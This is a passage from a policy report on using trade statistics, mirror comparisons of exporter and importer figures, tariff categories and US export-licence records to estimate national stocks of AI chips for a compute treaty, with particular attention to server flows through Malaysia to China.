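The United States has a ten-digit code specifically for graphics processors, 8542310040, but it doesn't seem to solve the problem of mixed codes. Most of Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processors, yet de Soyres and colleagues found that US imports under the code were far smaller than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply.

It appears that manufacturers usually build graphics processors into graphics cards or servers before exporting them. The importer then correctly declares a card or a server under customs rules, and enters nothing under the code for graphics processors. A state that imported 100,000 H100s in finished servers could therefore truthfully report that it had imported no graphics processors.

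Miller describes the same effect for semiconductors in general. Trade data record a phone shipped from China to the United States as a phone, whatever chips it contains. He estimates that the United States uses about $156 billion of chips a year and makes about $68 billion, but it reports only $40 billion of chip imports. Roughly $50 billion of chips must therefore enter inside other products. The estimate is rough because Miller assumes that the US share of world chip use matches its share of the world economy.

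Many of the chips in the $40 billion started out in the United States. Companies such as Intel and Texas Instruments make chips there, send them to countries such as Malaysia or Mexico for packaging, and bring them back. A treaty body could count these chips twice, as it could the dies TSMC made for Huawei, unless it recorded loose dies separately.

Assembly abroad can also distort estimates of a country's chip stock when trade figures are in dollars. De Soyres and colleagues describe Mexico as largely an assembler of high-tech hardware for the American market, with many of the parts coming from Taiwan. Suppose a board with eight AI chips enters Mexico at a value of $250,000 and leaves inside a server worth $320,000. Mexico's stock of AI chips has not changed, but its imports minus its exports are −$70,000. To use the stock identity, an analyst must convert each shipment into a number of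 chips, and the published totals don't contain the information needed to do so.

### Sorting the ten-digit codes

More detailed codes can still help researchers track AI-related trade. In *Trade in AI-Related Products* (2026), Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a large language model to decide which ten-digit US codes cover products for building and running AI infrastructure. These products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Their imports had grown by 73% since 2023, while all other imports had grown by 3%. These figures imply that the AI-related share was about 15% in 2023.

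The two groups began to diverge in early 2024, which is some evidence that the language model picked out codes connected to the AI boom. However, it sorted codes rather than shipments, so if a code covers both AI servers and ordinary ones, all of its trade goes in the same group. Waugh's category also includes many things a data centre needs besides AI chips, so it would probably be more useful for noticing that a country is building data centres than for counting the chips in them.

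Mexico and Taiwan together account for about half of US trade in these products, and Mexico is important for both imports and exports. A treaty body could therefore learn a lot about US supply from these two partners' records, provided it could recognise chips that crossed the Mexican border more than once.

Waugh also found that exemptions had shielded much of this trade from US tariffs, so importers would have had less reason to choose a wrong code to save on duty. A compute treaty would give them, or their governments, a new reason to choose a wrong code. Analysts would also have to repeat his method for each country, because the last digits of the codes differ between countries and the UN's public figures leave them out.

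### Epoch AI's estimate of where chips end up

The most direct attempt to estimate computing power from customs records is AI Chip Imports, an open database that Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz introduced in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* explains that the database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. The production data are necessary because import statistics don't include chips that China makes and keeps.

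The method relies on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, according to Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026). The chips come from several designers and many sellers, but any that Taiwan doesn't keep should appear in its export records. Starting from the importing countries would be much harder, because it would require sorting AI servers from ordinary ones in every country's figures. This advantage will shrink if companies package more AI chips elsewhere.

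The resulting shares of computing power since 2022, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, include Chinese-made chips. The American share of new computing power was 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share of the number of chips is larger than its share of computing power, about 18% compared with 10%, because it relies more on weaker chips. This implies that the average AI chip in China has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere.

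A different method gives a similar result for the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up the performance of known AI supercomputers and found about 75% of it in the United States and 15% in China. That dataset later became part of Epoch AI's own collection, and de Soyres and colleagues note that it covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of world capacity. The agreement is therefore fairly weak evidence, but it suggests that the import figures aren't badly wrong about the United States.

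The Chinese figure of about 10% is less certain because it depends a good deal on how researchers allow for smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The difference between those two numbers is more than 6% of the world total of around 20 million H100e.

National shares are too coarse to test most declarations. With a world total of 20 million H100e, rounding a country's share to the nearest percentage point can shift its figure by up to 100,000 H100e, which equals the tier boundary in the earlier example. The Epoch AI data can support the claim that the United States has several times as much computing power as China, but they can't show whether a state with half a per cent of the world total has crossed that boundary.

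### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

For a smaller state, a treaty body might look for a sudden change instead of trying to calculate the whole stock. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia are a good test of that approach. Tom's Hardware gives these values for computer systems, from Taiwan's International Trade Administration:

| Month | Exports to Malaysia |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | $3.4 million |
| March 2024 | $401.9 million |
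| March 2025 | $1,873.9 million |

Other reports describe the same surge. According to Fudzilla (2025), Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of processors from Taiwan in two months of 2025, more than in all of 2024.

The Taiwanese figures cover everything under heading 8471, from laptops to AI servers, but an increase of more than 500 times in two years would be very hard to explain with laptops. Higher prices can't explain it either, though they sometimes account for much of a rise in value. Tom's Hardware reports that the value of China's chip exports rose by 72.6% in January and February 2026 while the number of chips rose by only 13.7%, so the average price rose by about half.

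If the March 2025 exports had consisted entirely of H100 servers, at about $40,000 per chip, Malaysia would have received about 47,000 H100s in one month. This estimate is rough because some of the money paid for other equipment, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same price. Knowing the number of machines shipped would narrow the estimate considerably. A server with eight H100s costs about $320,000 at that price, while a laptop might cost $1,000, so the average value per machine would show which kind dominated.

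In April 2025, Lennart Heim, who researches computing power and AI policy, drew attention to a pattern in the figures consistent with AI chips under 8471.80, the code that de Soyres and colleagues associate with server boards. He thought buyers might be rushing to get ahead of American export controls due to take effect on 15 May under the AI Diffusion Rule. But he also suggested that companies might just be processing the hardware in Malaysia before sending it elsewhere.

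Taiwan's exports to Malaysia began to climb steeply in December 2023, shortly after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China. The timing fits several explanations. Chinese companies might have wanted smuggled chips, or they might have moved their work to Malaysian data centres that could buy the chips lawfully. The rise was also not limited to Malaysia. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand and Laos all set first-half records in 2025. An official report quoted by the Taipei Times (2025) attributed these records to supply chains moving out of China and to demand for AI.

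The American government asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. According to Fortune (2025), the Malaysian trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". Taiwan's export statistics can't show whether this happened, because they end with the delivery to Malaysia. The next records to check are Malaysia's exports and China's imports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a gap of more than $3 billion between them.

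Even a chip that stayed in Malaysia might be used for someone in another country. In June 2025 Malaysia was checking reports that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data and planned to take the finished AI models home, according to Fortune (2025). Import records would be correct in such a case but would not show this use of the chips.

If a treaty had been in force, the surge would have justified asking Malaysia for an explanation, but it couldn't have proved on its own that a declaration was false. If Malaysia had declared that its stock of AI chips hadn't grown in early 2025, it would have needed to show that the machines didn't contain AI chips or had left the country.

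### Defining a chip by its performance

In January 2026 the United States created a customs category much closer to what a treaty would need. The presidential proclamation behind it, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips from 15 January.

The tariff covers goods under customs codes 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but only if they are, or contain, a logic chip with particular specifications (EY 2026). An importer therefore has to consider which chips a server contains. Miller suggested in 2025 that tariffs on Chinese chips should work this way, because a duty on chips imported on their own would miss most of them.

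To qualify, a chip must fall within one of two bands for both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth, the speed at which data move between the chip and its memory. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* gives the limits:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|
| More than 14,000 and less than 17,500 | More than 4,500 and less than 5,000 |
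| More than 20,800 and less than 21,100 | More than 5,800 and less than 6,200 |

These bands are narrow enough to pick out individual products. The tariff covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*. The H200 and H100 have the same TPP, 15,824, but the H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H100 falls outside the band because its bandwidth is only about 3,350.

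The tariff's annex, in a copy published by the logistics company Gomsa (2026), also closes some loopholes. Some chips can skip zeros in a calculation, which lets manufacturers advertise about twice the normal speed. The annex requires the normal figure, because an importer could otherwise quote the higher speed for an H200 and move it above the band. The bandwidth figure includes memory inside the chip's package and separate memory chips, but excludes memory that the processor reaches over a network.

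Importers file covered goods under a special heading, 9903.79.01, according to C.H. Robinson's *Guidance on Section 232 Semiconductor Import Duties for 2026* (2026). Goods with the same ordinary codes but different specifications go under 9903.79.02. American customs should therefore have the importer's statement of whether shipments under those two headings contain a chip within the bands, which the ordinary HS codes don't show.

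A treaty couldn't simply copy the bands, because they leave out the H100 and faster chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, and a designer could avoid them by slightly changing a chip's speed. A minimum TPP would work better but would be hard to choose. A minimum of 14,000 would exclude the 1.5 million H20s that Chinese customers bought, since an H20 has a TPP of only about 2,400. A minimum low enough to include the H20 would also include many gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300.

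The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, and the RTX 4090 about 1,000. A treaty could separate the two by covering any chip above a fairly low TPP that also had, for example, more than 2,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Negotiators would have to revise these limits as gaming cards improved and as designers such as Huawei turned to slower memory.

The tariff also exempts many uses, including American data centres, research, repairs and start-ups, according to Baker McKenzie (2026), but a treaty body would need to count chips regardless of their intended use. It would also need to cover loose processors under code 8542.31, which EY doesn't list among the tariff's codes.

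The biggest change would be to the quantity on the form. A server with eight H200s counts as one machine in ordinary trade statistics. A treaty entry would have to give the part number and the number of qualifying chips, so that the treaty body could calculate the server's total TPP, which is 126,592, the same as eight H100s. Customs officers can't measure TPP at a port, but they could look up the part number in a list supplied by the chip designers and open a sample of servers to check for false descriptions.

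States could add such a category to their own tariff schedules, as the United States did, without waiting for a change to the international codes. The World Customs Organization usually revises those codes about every five years, and an AI chip can become outdated sooner than that. But if each state wrote its own definition, the same server could fall in the category when it left Taiwan and not when it arrived in Malaysia. The treaty would have to set one definition and one list of part numbers for all states.

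## Where exporters' and importers' figures disagree

When a server moves from Malaysia to China, customs offices in both countries should record it. A mirror comparison sets the two records side by side:

gap = importer's recorded imports − exporter's recorded exports

Economists use gaps between exporters' and importers' figures to look for smuggling and tax evasion. The method suits a treaty body because two governments collect the figures separately, and a state that falsifies its own records can't change its partner's. But the figures rarely match even when both governments report honestly, so the analyst first has to estimate how large a gap honest reporting would produce.

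### Why honest records differ

| Cause | Effect on the comparison | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values don't | The importer's figure is slightly higher | Compare numbers of machines as well as values |
| Goods leave in one month and arrive in another | Gaps appear and later reverse | Compare totals over a year or more |
| The two sides choose different HS codes | One code shows a gap and another shows the opposite gap | Add the related codes together |
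| The importer records the country of origin, the exporter the destination | Gaps can be very large in either direction | Ask for the country of dispatch as well |
| Goods pass through a port without clearing customs | The port's country may record no trade at all | Ask for transit records |

Freight explains little of the difference between exporters' and importers' figures for AI servers. AI Analytics explains that American export values exclude international freight and insurance beyond the US port. Most countries include those costs in their import values, and they can be substantial for bulky goods. But a server with eight H100s weighs only about 130 kilograms, so flying it across Asia might cost about a thousand dollars, well under 1% of its price.

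Delays are usually short too, unless the goods are stored. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion. Because the UN counts Hong Kong and the mainland separately, as Miller notes, those chips could appear in a supplier's exports to Hong Kong months before they appeared in the mainland's imports.

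The largest honest gaps come from the difference between origin and destination. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a $400,000 server to a Malaysian distributor, who sells it at the same price to a Chinese buyer, and everybody fills in the forms truthfully:

| Country | What its statistics contain |
|---|---|
| Taiwan | $400,000 export to Malaysia |
| Malaysia | $400,000 import from Taiwan and $400,000 export to China |
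| China | $400,000 import from Taiwan |

When Malaysia re-exports Taiwanese goods to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, Malaysia records an export to China, and China records an import from Taiwan. Even when all three report honestly, these re-exports make China's recorded imports from Taiwan higher than Taiwan's recorded exports to China, and China's recorded imports from Malaysia lower than Malaysia's recorded exports to China.

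Published figures for one country's exports can also disagree with each other. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.401 billion, while Tom's Hardware gives $1.874 billion for the same month. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration. Revisions or different product definitions might explain the difference of more than half a billion dollars.

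### Missing imports and missing antiques

The best-known use of mirror comparison is *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei. For each product, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in the late 1990s with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. Chinese importers could save tax by declaring too little, while Hong Kong exporters had no such reason to lie.

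Fisman and Wei didn't treat the gap itself as proof of evasion. They asked whether it was wider for products with higher taxes:

log(recorded exports) − log(recorded imports) = a + b × tax rate

"Tax Rates and Tax Evasion: Evidence from 'Missing Imports' in China" (Fisman and Wei, 2004) compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. It estimated that each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3% more evasion. Freight and shipping delays would produce this pattern only if they also rose with the tax rate, and there is little reason to expect that. The gap between the two sets of figures also tended to be wider when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests that importers were passing off highly taxed goods as those products.

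Their later paper, *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009), is closer to the AI chip case. Many countries restrict exports of antiques, so exporters have a reason to hide them, but American importers have much less. Fisman and Wei found that US customs recorded more of this trade than the exporting countries did, and that the gap was larger for countries with more corruption. They found no such pattern for toys, which exporters have no need to smuggle.

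A treaty body could use laptops in the same way, since they have their own HS code and face few export controls. If Malaysia's and China's figures matched for laptops but not for servers, general differences in record-keeping would be a poor explanation for the server gap. The treaty body could also check whether that gap widened each time the United States tightened its controls.

### China's server imports from Malaysia

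Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. She describes the figures as consistent with smuggling, not as proof of it.

The missing $3.2 billion would buy 80,000 H100s at $40,000 each, or more computing power in newer chips. In the largest alleged diversion case in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), servers worth $2.5 billion held about 141,000 H100e. At that rate, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Depending on the chips, the gap could therefore be somewhat below or well above the 100,000 H100e tier boundary in the earlier example.

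Freight can't explain the gap, because shipping would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers. Delays could explain it only if billions of dollars' worth of servers were already on their way to China when 2024 began. A middleman's profit could account for a little more. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If exporters declared what they had paid and importers declared what they were charged, Malaysia's $0.6 billion could become $1.2 billion in the Chinese figures, which would still leave $2.6 billion unexplained.

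A more serious possibility is that exporters and importers used different customs codes. If Malaysian exporters declared the machines as boards or parts, Malaysia's figure for servers would be too low, though adding the related codes together would reveal most such errors.

But an exporter may choose the wrong customs code on purpose. In June 2026 Malaysian customs seized 72 servers containing advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Someone had declared them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the servers in another shipment were described as electric components. If either shipment had reached China, Malaysia would not have recorded a server export,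 but a truthful Chinese importer would have declared servers.

If China consistently records country of origin, re-exports of Taiwanese servers would not explain the gap, because they would make Malaysia's figure higher than China's, as in the example above. For a server to appear under Malaysia in the Chinese figures, someone must have made it in Malaysia or told Chinese customs that it was made there.

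The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023, according to TrendForce, and Supermicro's new capacity there, up to 5,000 racks a month, began shipping by the end of 2024. If a distributor in Singapore or Hong Kong bought some of these racks and sold them to China, Malaysia would record exports to Singapore or Hong Kong, while China would record imports from Malaysia. The figures would then disagree without anyone having lied. If a rack of ordinary servers costs $100,000, less than seven months of full output from Supermicro's factory could account for the whole gap.

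A shift in production is probably the best innocent explanation for a gap between exporters' and importers' figures, and such a shift may already have changed China's imports of chipmaking tools. Chinese customs data show $3.4 billion of these imports from Malaysia in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34%. American toolmakers have factories in Malaysia and Singapore, so they could have caused much of this change by moving production there.

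The missing $3.2 billion is too small to show up in Malaysia's headline trade figures. Spread over two years, it is about $133 million a month. That is less than half a per cent of Malaysia's exports in December 2025, which came to about RM153 billion, going by the totals in the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026).

Taiwanese figures offer a weak check on whether smuggling on this scale was possible. Malaysia received about $4.9 billion of graphics processors from Taiwan in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to government data that TrendForce cites from a post on X. The gap is less than 30% of the combined total, so enough hardware reached Malaysia to account for it. However, those imports would also have supplied Malaysia's own new data centres.

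Malaysian officials could learn much more from individual export entries. In November 2026 a deputy trade minister announced a review, with help from customs, of whether companies had re-exported chips that came through the country (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). If the review covers locally made servers sent to Singapore and Hong Kong, it could show how much of the gap comes from Johor's factories. Given the seizures, smuggling probably accounts for some of the rest.

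### The 75-fold gap between China and Taiwan

SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, has reported a much larger discrepancy. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. The paper says such statistics make chip smuggling undeniable.

Nanos and colleagues attribute the gap to China recording where goods were made and Taiwan recording where it ships them. This would produce a large gap even if every shipment were lawful. They acknowledge that the customs code also covers general-purpose servers, which manufacturers can sell to China without breaking US export rules. If those servers go through Hong Kong, Taiwan lists them under Hong Kong and China lists them under Taiwan.

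Some AI chips also reached China lawfully. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between their introduction in 2024 and the US restrictions of April 2025. Any H20 servers that Taiwanese factories made and shipped through another territory would have widened the gap. H200s from the Hong Kong stockpile, some of which Beijing has allowed into the mainland, would have widened it too.

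A ratio of 75 is also less precise than it sounds, because the Taiwanese figure is so small. Suppose China records $3 billion in imports of Taiwanese servers and Taiwan records $40 million in direct exports to China. If a lawful buyer switches a $40 million order from the Hong Kong route to a direct flight, the ratio falls from 75 to 37.5, although China receives the same machines. A treaty body should use the difference in dollars, or preferably in number of machines.

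Comparing Taiwan's total server exports with all countries' total imports of Taiwanese-made servers could remove many of the discrepancies caused by shipping through third countries. A server that went through Malaysia would appear once on each side. Any country that imported far more servers from Taiwan than it re-exported or held in known data centres combined would need to explain the difference.

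Research databases are not well suited to comparing exporters' and importers' figures. World Trade Atlas warns that its BACI figures credit trading hubs as suppliers and don't subtract re-exports. BACI also combines the exporter's and importer's reports into a single estimate, which is useful to most economists but removes the disagreement that a treaty body would want to examine.

Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of re-exported chips. If they are right, a comparison limited to Southeast Asia would miss the main route.

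### Working back from the average price

The stronger part of their argument is about prices. They divide the value of Indonesian and Malaysian server trade by the number of units and get an average of $350,000 to $450,000. They infer that much of the trade must be in AI servers, since ordinary servers cost far less.

The arithmetic supports them, at least if a unit is one server. However many ordinary servers are in the mix, their share of the total value can't exceed a simple limit:

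ordinary servers' share of value ≤ price of an ordinary server ÷ average price

If an ordinary server costs $10,000 and the average is $400,000, ordinary servers make up at most 2.5% of the total value, so nearly all the money would have paid for very expensive machines. Even at $40,000 each, ordinary servers could make up no more than 10%.

But customs forms might count a whole rack as one unit. Factories in Johor ship complete racks, and a rack of forty ordinary servers at $10,000 each would also come to $400,000. Weight could distinguish such a rack from an eight-chip AI server. The AI server costs roughly $3,000 per kilogram, while a full rack of ordinary servers might weigh a tonne and cost about $400 per kilogram. Many customs offices publish weights, so this would be easy to check.

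Seizures provide another check on prices. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that Malaysia found 30 servers worth $12 million in one shipment, or about $400,000 each, which is in the middle of the range that Nanos and colleagues found. But OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026) reports that the 72 servers seized in June were worth $13 million, or only about $180,000 each. These servers may have held older or fewer chips, or somebody may have understated their value. An inspector who looked only for averages above $350,000 would have missed them.

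How to interpret a price also depends on which leg of the journey it covers. An average of $400,000 on Taiwan's exports to Malaysia would be equally consistent with a lawful Malaysian data centre and a smuggling route. The same average on China's imports would be much harder to explain as lawful trade, because the United States barred most sales of such machines to China.

Nanos and colleagues report that average prices rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded those for servers going to the United States. They infer that more of the chips going through Malaysia to China are AI chips. The higher average suggests a larger share of AI servers than in US shipments, but not a larger number, since the United States buys far more servers of every kind.

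Lawful H200 purchases could account for part of the rise. Crawford cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 of the chips in recent months. Five such companies would have about 50,000 chips, worth about $2 billion in finished servers. Nanos and colleagues put the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, so these purchases would explain less than a fifth of it.

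At $400,000 a server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. Their total computing capacity would be 220,000 H100e if the chips are H100s and about 500,000 H100e if they are Nvidia's newer B200s. Average prices can therefore show that AI servers are probably present, but the servers' computing capacity could still vary widely.

Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. This may soon help explain China's recorded imports of $400,000 machines from the region. If those countries were supplying China with AI servers, the imports should fall once stocks in the region run out. If the machines were really racks of ordinary servers, the imports should continue.

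### Fifty traced shipments

C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used individual Southeast Asian trade records instead of national totals. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

The 50 shipments averaged $268,000 each, less than the price of one server with eight H100s. At $40,000 per chip, they would have contained about 335 H100s in total. Their combined value is less than half a per cent of the Malaysia–China gap, even though C4ADS covered more countries and a longer period.

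C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. This method would miss chips that a smuggler declares as "computer components", though a mirror comparison might still catch the shipment. The 50 cases are therefore evidence that these routes exist, but a treaty body could learn very little from them about the volume of trade.

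Shipment records are useful because they can include product names, companies and carriers. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found goods described as a "GeForce NVIDIA H100" in records of a shipment flown from Malaysia to China. Nvidia sells GeForce cards for gaming and the H100 for data centres, so no such product exists. The group suspected that the label might disguise restricted H100s. It could also be a clerk's mistake, but an inspector would still know which shipment to ask about.

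C4ADS also searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts. Purchase records like these can confirm that chips arrived even when neither customs office has a usable record.

### Why China records the imports

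Chinese importers have had little reason to hide the chips from their own customs officers. American law restricts the export, but selling the chips inside China isn't illegal, as Epoch AI points out. China normally charges no tariff on servers. It does charge value-added tax, but a business can usually deduct it later if it has the customs paperwork, which gives the buyer a reason to declare the import honestly.

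The exporter, by contrast, may be breaking American law, and since 14 July 2025 it has also needed a Malaysian permit to export high-performance American AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). A truthful export form would draw attention to the shipment. The incentives are the same in the antiques trade, where exporters hide goods that importers have no need to hide.

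Malaysia's permit requirement could narrow the gap by discouraging smuggling, or widen it by giving exporters another reason to lie. Monthly figures from before and after the requirement began would be more informative than the two-year total, especially if compared with the number of machines China imported.

China's own policy has begun to weaken importers' incentive to make honest declarations. After the United States lifted its H20 restrictions in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, and it has not approved large-scale imports of the H200. A buyer without Beijing's approval may now also want to misdescribe a server on the Chinese customs form. If the exporter and importer both do this, the two countries' figures will agree even though the chips still arrive.

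### If a treaty used the figures

A treaty would give the Chinese government its own reason to want lower import figures. At present, it loses nothing by recording $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia. If a treaty body converted those servers into H100e and added them to China's estimated stock, those imports could move China into a higher tier or expose a false declaration.

A government could distort its import figures without persuading thousands of importers to lie. Its customs agency could change how it classifies servers, publish only broad categories, or leave some shipments out of the statistics. Fisman and Wei found that private importers evaded more tax when rates were only a few percentage points higher, so a government would probably respond to the difference between two treaty tiers.

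If China underreported its imports, there would still be a gap wherever exporters kept honest records, but the exporter's figure would now be higher. Comparing the figures could work for direct sales from Taiwan, but it would work badly for smuggled chips, because the Malaysian middleman already hides the export. For those chips, the treaty body would have to start from Taiwan's exports to Malaysia and ask Malaysia to show where the machines were.

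Figures from before the treaty would be more trustworthy, because Chinese importers and officials recorded them without knowing that anyone would use them to count AI chips. They also cover years when China was building up its opening stock. A treaty body, or any state thinking of joining one, should save the detailed monthly data before negotiations begin. If China later revised its 2024 and 2025 server imports downwards, inspectors could compare the new figures with the saved copies and ask why.

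## Export-licence and transit-permit records

Customs totals can show that expensive servers reached China, but not who bought them or which chips they contain. A licence file includes these details because a government needs to know who wants the chips, and what for, before it can approve the sale. The United States probably holds more of these files on AI chips than any other government. Its export law also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a Taiwanese company that sends Nvidia servers to China may need an American licence even if the servers never enter the United States.

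### What exporters put on the forms

An exporter that needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before shipping the goods. If the goods leave from the United States, the exporter also files an electronic declaration, which customs officers use for enforcement and the Census Bureau uses for trade statistics.

| | Licence application | Export filing |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before shipping | At each shipment |
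| Goods | Model, technical specifications, export-control classification | Tariff code, description and, for licensed goods, export-control classification |
| Quantity and value | What the exporter wants to ship | What the exporter ships |
| Customer | Purchaser, recipients and end user | Final recipient, who may be a reseller |
| Purpose | Stated end use | None |
| Shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia | Included if it needs an American licence | Not included |

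A treaty body could calculate computing capacity directly from the model and quantity. An application for 1,000 servers with eight H200s each covers 8,000 H100e, whereas a customs entry for the same shipment might record only 1,000 machines.

The end user and end use are harder to trust, because the applicant supplies both. If the buyer plans to pass the servers on, the end user listed in the file will be false. Even then, inspectors would know which company to visit and how many chips to look for.

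American export filings come closer to recording movement, but they cover only goods leaving the United States. Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, and much server assembly happens there or in Mexico. A server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia has a Taiwanese export declaration but no American one. American law generally requires the exporter to keep records of a controlled sale for five years, but BIS has to request them.

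US exporters don't have to file export declarations for most licence-free goods bound for Canada. This exception exists because, since 1990, the two countries have used each other's import figures as their own export statistics. Comparing one country's export figures with the other's import figures would show almost no gap, since both come from the same forms.

### Permission to ship and chips shipped

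An export licence sets the maximum that an exporter may send. It usually lasts four years and can cover many shipments or none. In August 2025 the United States licensed some sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to Chinese customers, but later that month Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that it hadn't yet shipped any under those licences. If a treaty body had added the licensed chips to its count of China's stock, it would have included chips that China didn't have.

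Suppose BIS licenses 100,000 H200s for a Chinese buyer, the seller ships 40,000 of them from the United States to Hong Kong, and Beijing lets 10,000 of those into the mainland. The licence, the export filings and the mainland's import records would each show a different number of chips, and all three would be accurate. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so the United States would regard all 40,000 as having arrived in China.

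To get from licences to imports, a treaty body would need three more numbers:

imports = licensed quantity − unused part + sales that needed no licence + smuggled chips

When goods leave from the United States, export filings can show how much of a licence went unused, because the exporter has to cite the licence on each filing. For goods that leave from Taiwan, the treaty body would need the exporter's delivery records. Sales that needed no licence are the bigger problem, at least for China's existing stock of chips, because for years American rules didn't require a licence for the most popular chip models.

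### Which sales needed a licence

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dates the first American controls on AI chips to 7 October 2022. These controls required licences for the most powerful chips bound for China. Nvidia's A800 and H800 fell outside the limits, so for about a year the company could sell them to Chinese customers without a licence.

A second rule, effective 17 November 2023, changed the limits to cover more chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also created a notification for some chips just below the restricted level, which gives BIS a record of the sale even when no licence is needed. The most useful change for a treaty body was a worldwide licence requirement based on the buyer's headquarters. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia now needed a licence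 for chips that a Malaysian company could buy without one. The requirement covers companies from every country under an American arms embargo, which is more than 20 countries according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which again fell outside the limits. Washington began to require licences for it only in April 2025, through a letter to Nvidia rather than a published rule. H20s that China imported before then would not have needed one. H20s, A800s, H800s and the A100s sold before the first controls make up most of ChinaTalk's total for China's lawful purchases of foreign chips, so American licence files would omit most of it.

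Licence records have a similar gap for memory. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes several US rules, the first of which added high-bandwidth memory to the China controls in December 2024. But Samsung made large shipments to China that month before the compliance deadline, so a treaty body would have to ask Samsung about them.

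#### The disputed months of 2025 and 2026

The headquarters requirement became uncertain in 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that in January the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement, for the most powerful chips, to a different section of the regulations. After BIS said in May that it wouldn't enforce that rule, exporters could argue that the requirement had lapsed with the rest of the rule.

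BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the matter. Quartz (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap, and that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

If a seller believed in 2025 that it didn't need a licence to supply a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, it wouldn't have applied for one, whether or not it was right about the law. For a treaty body, a lack of licence records from those months is therefore weak evidence that no sale took place.

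#### The H200 and its long way round

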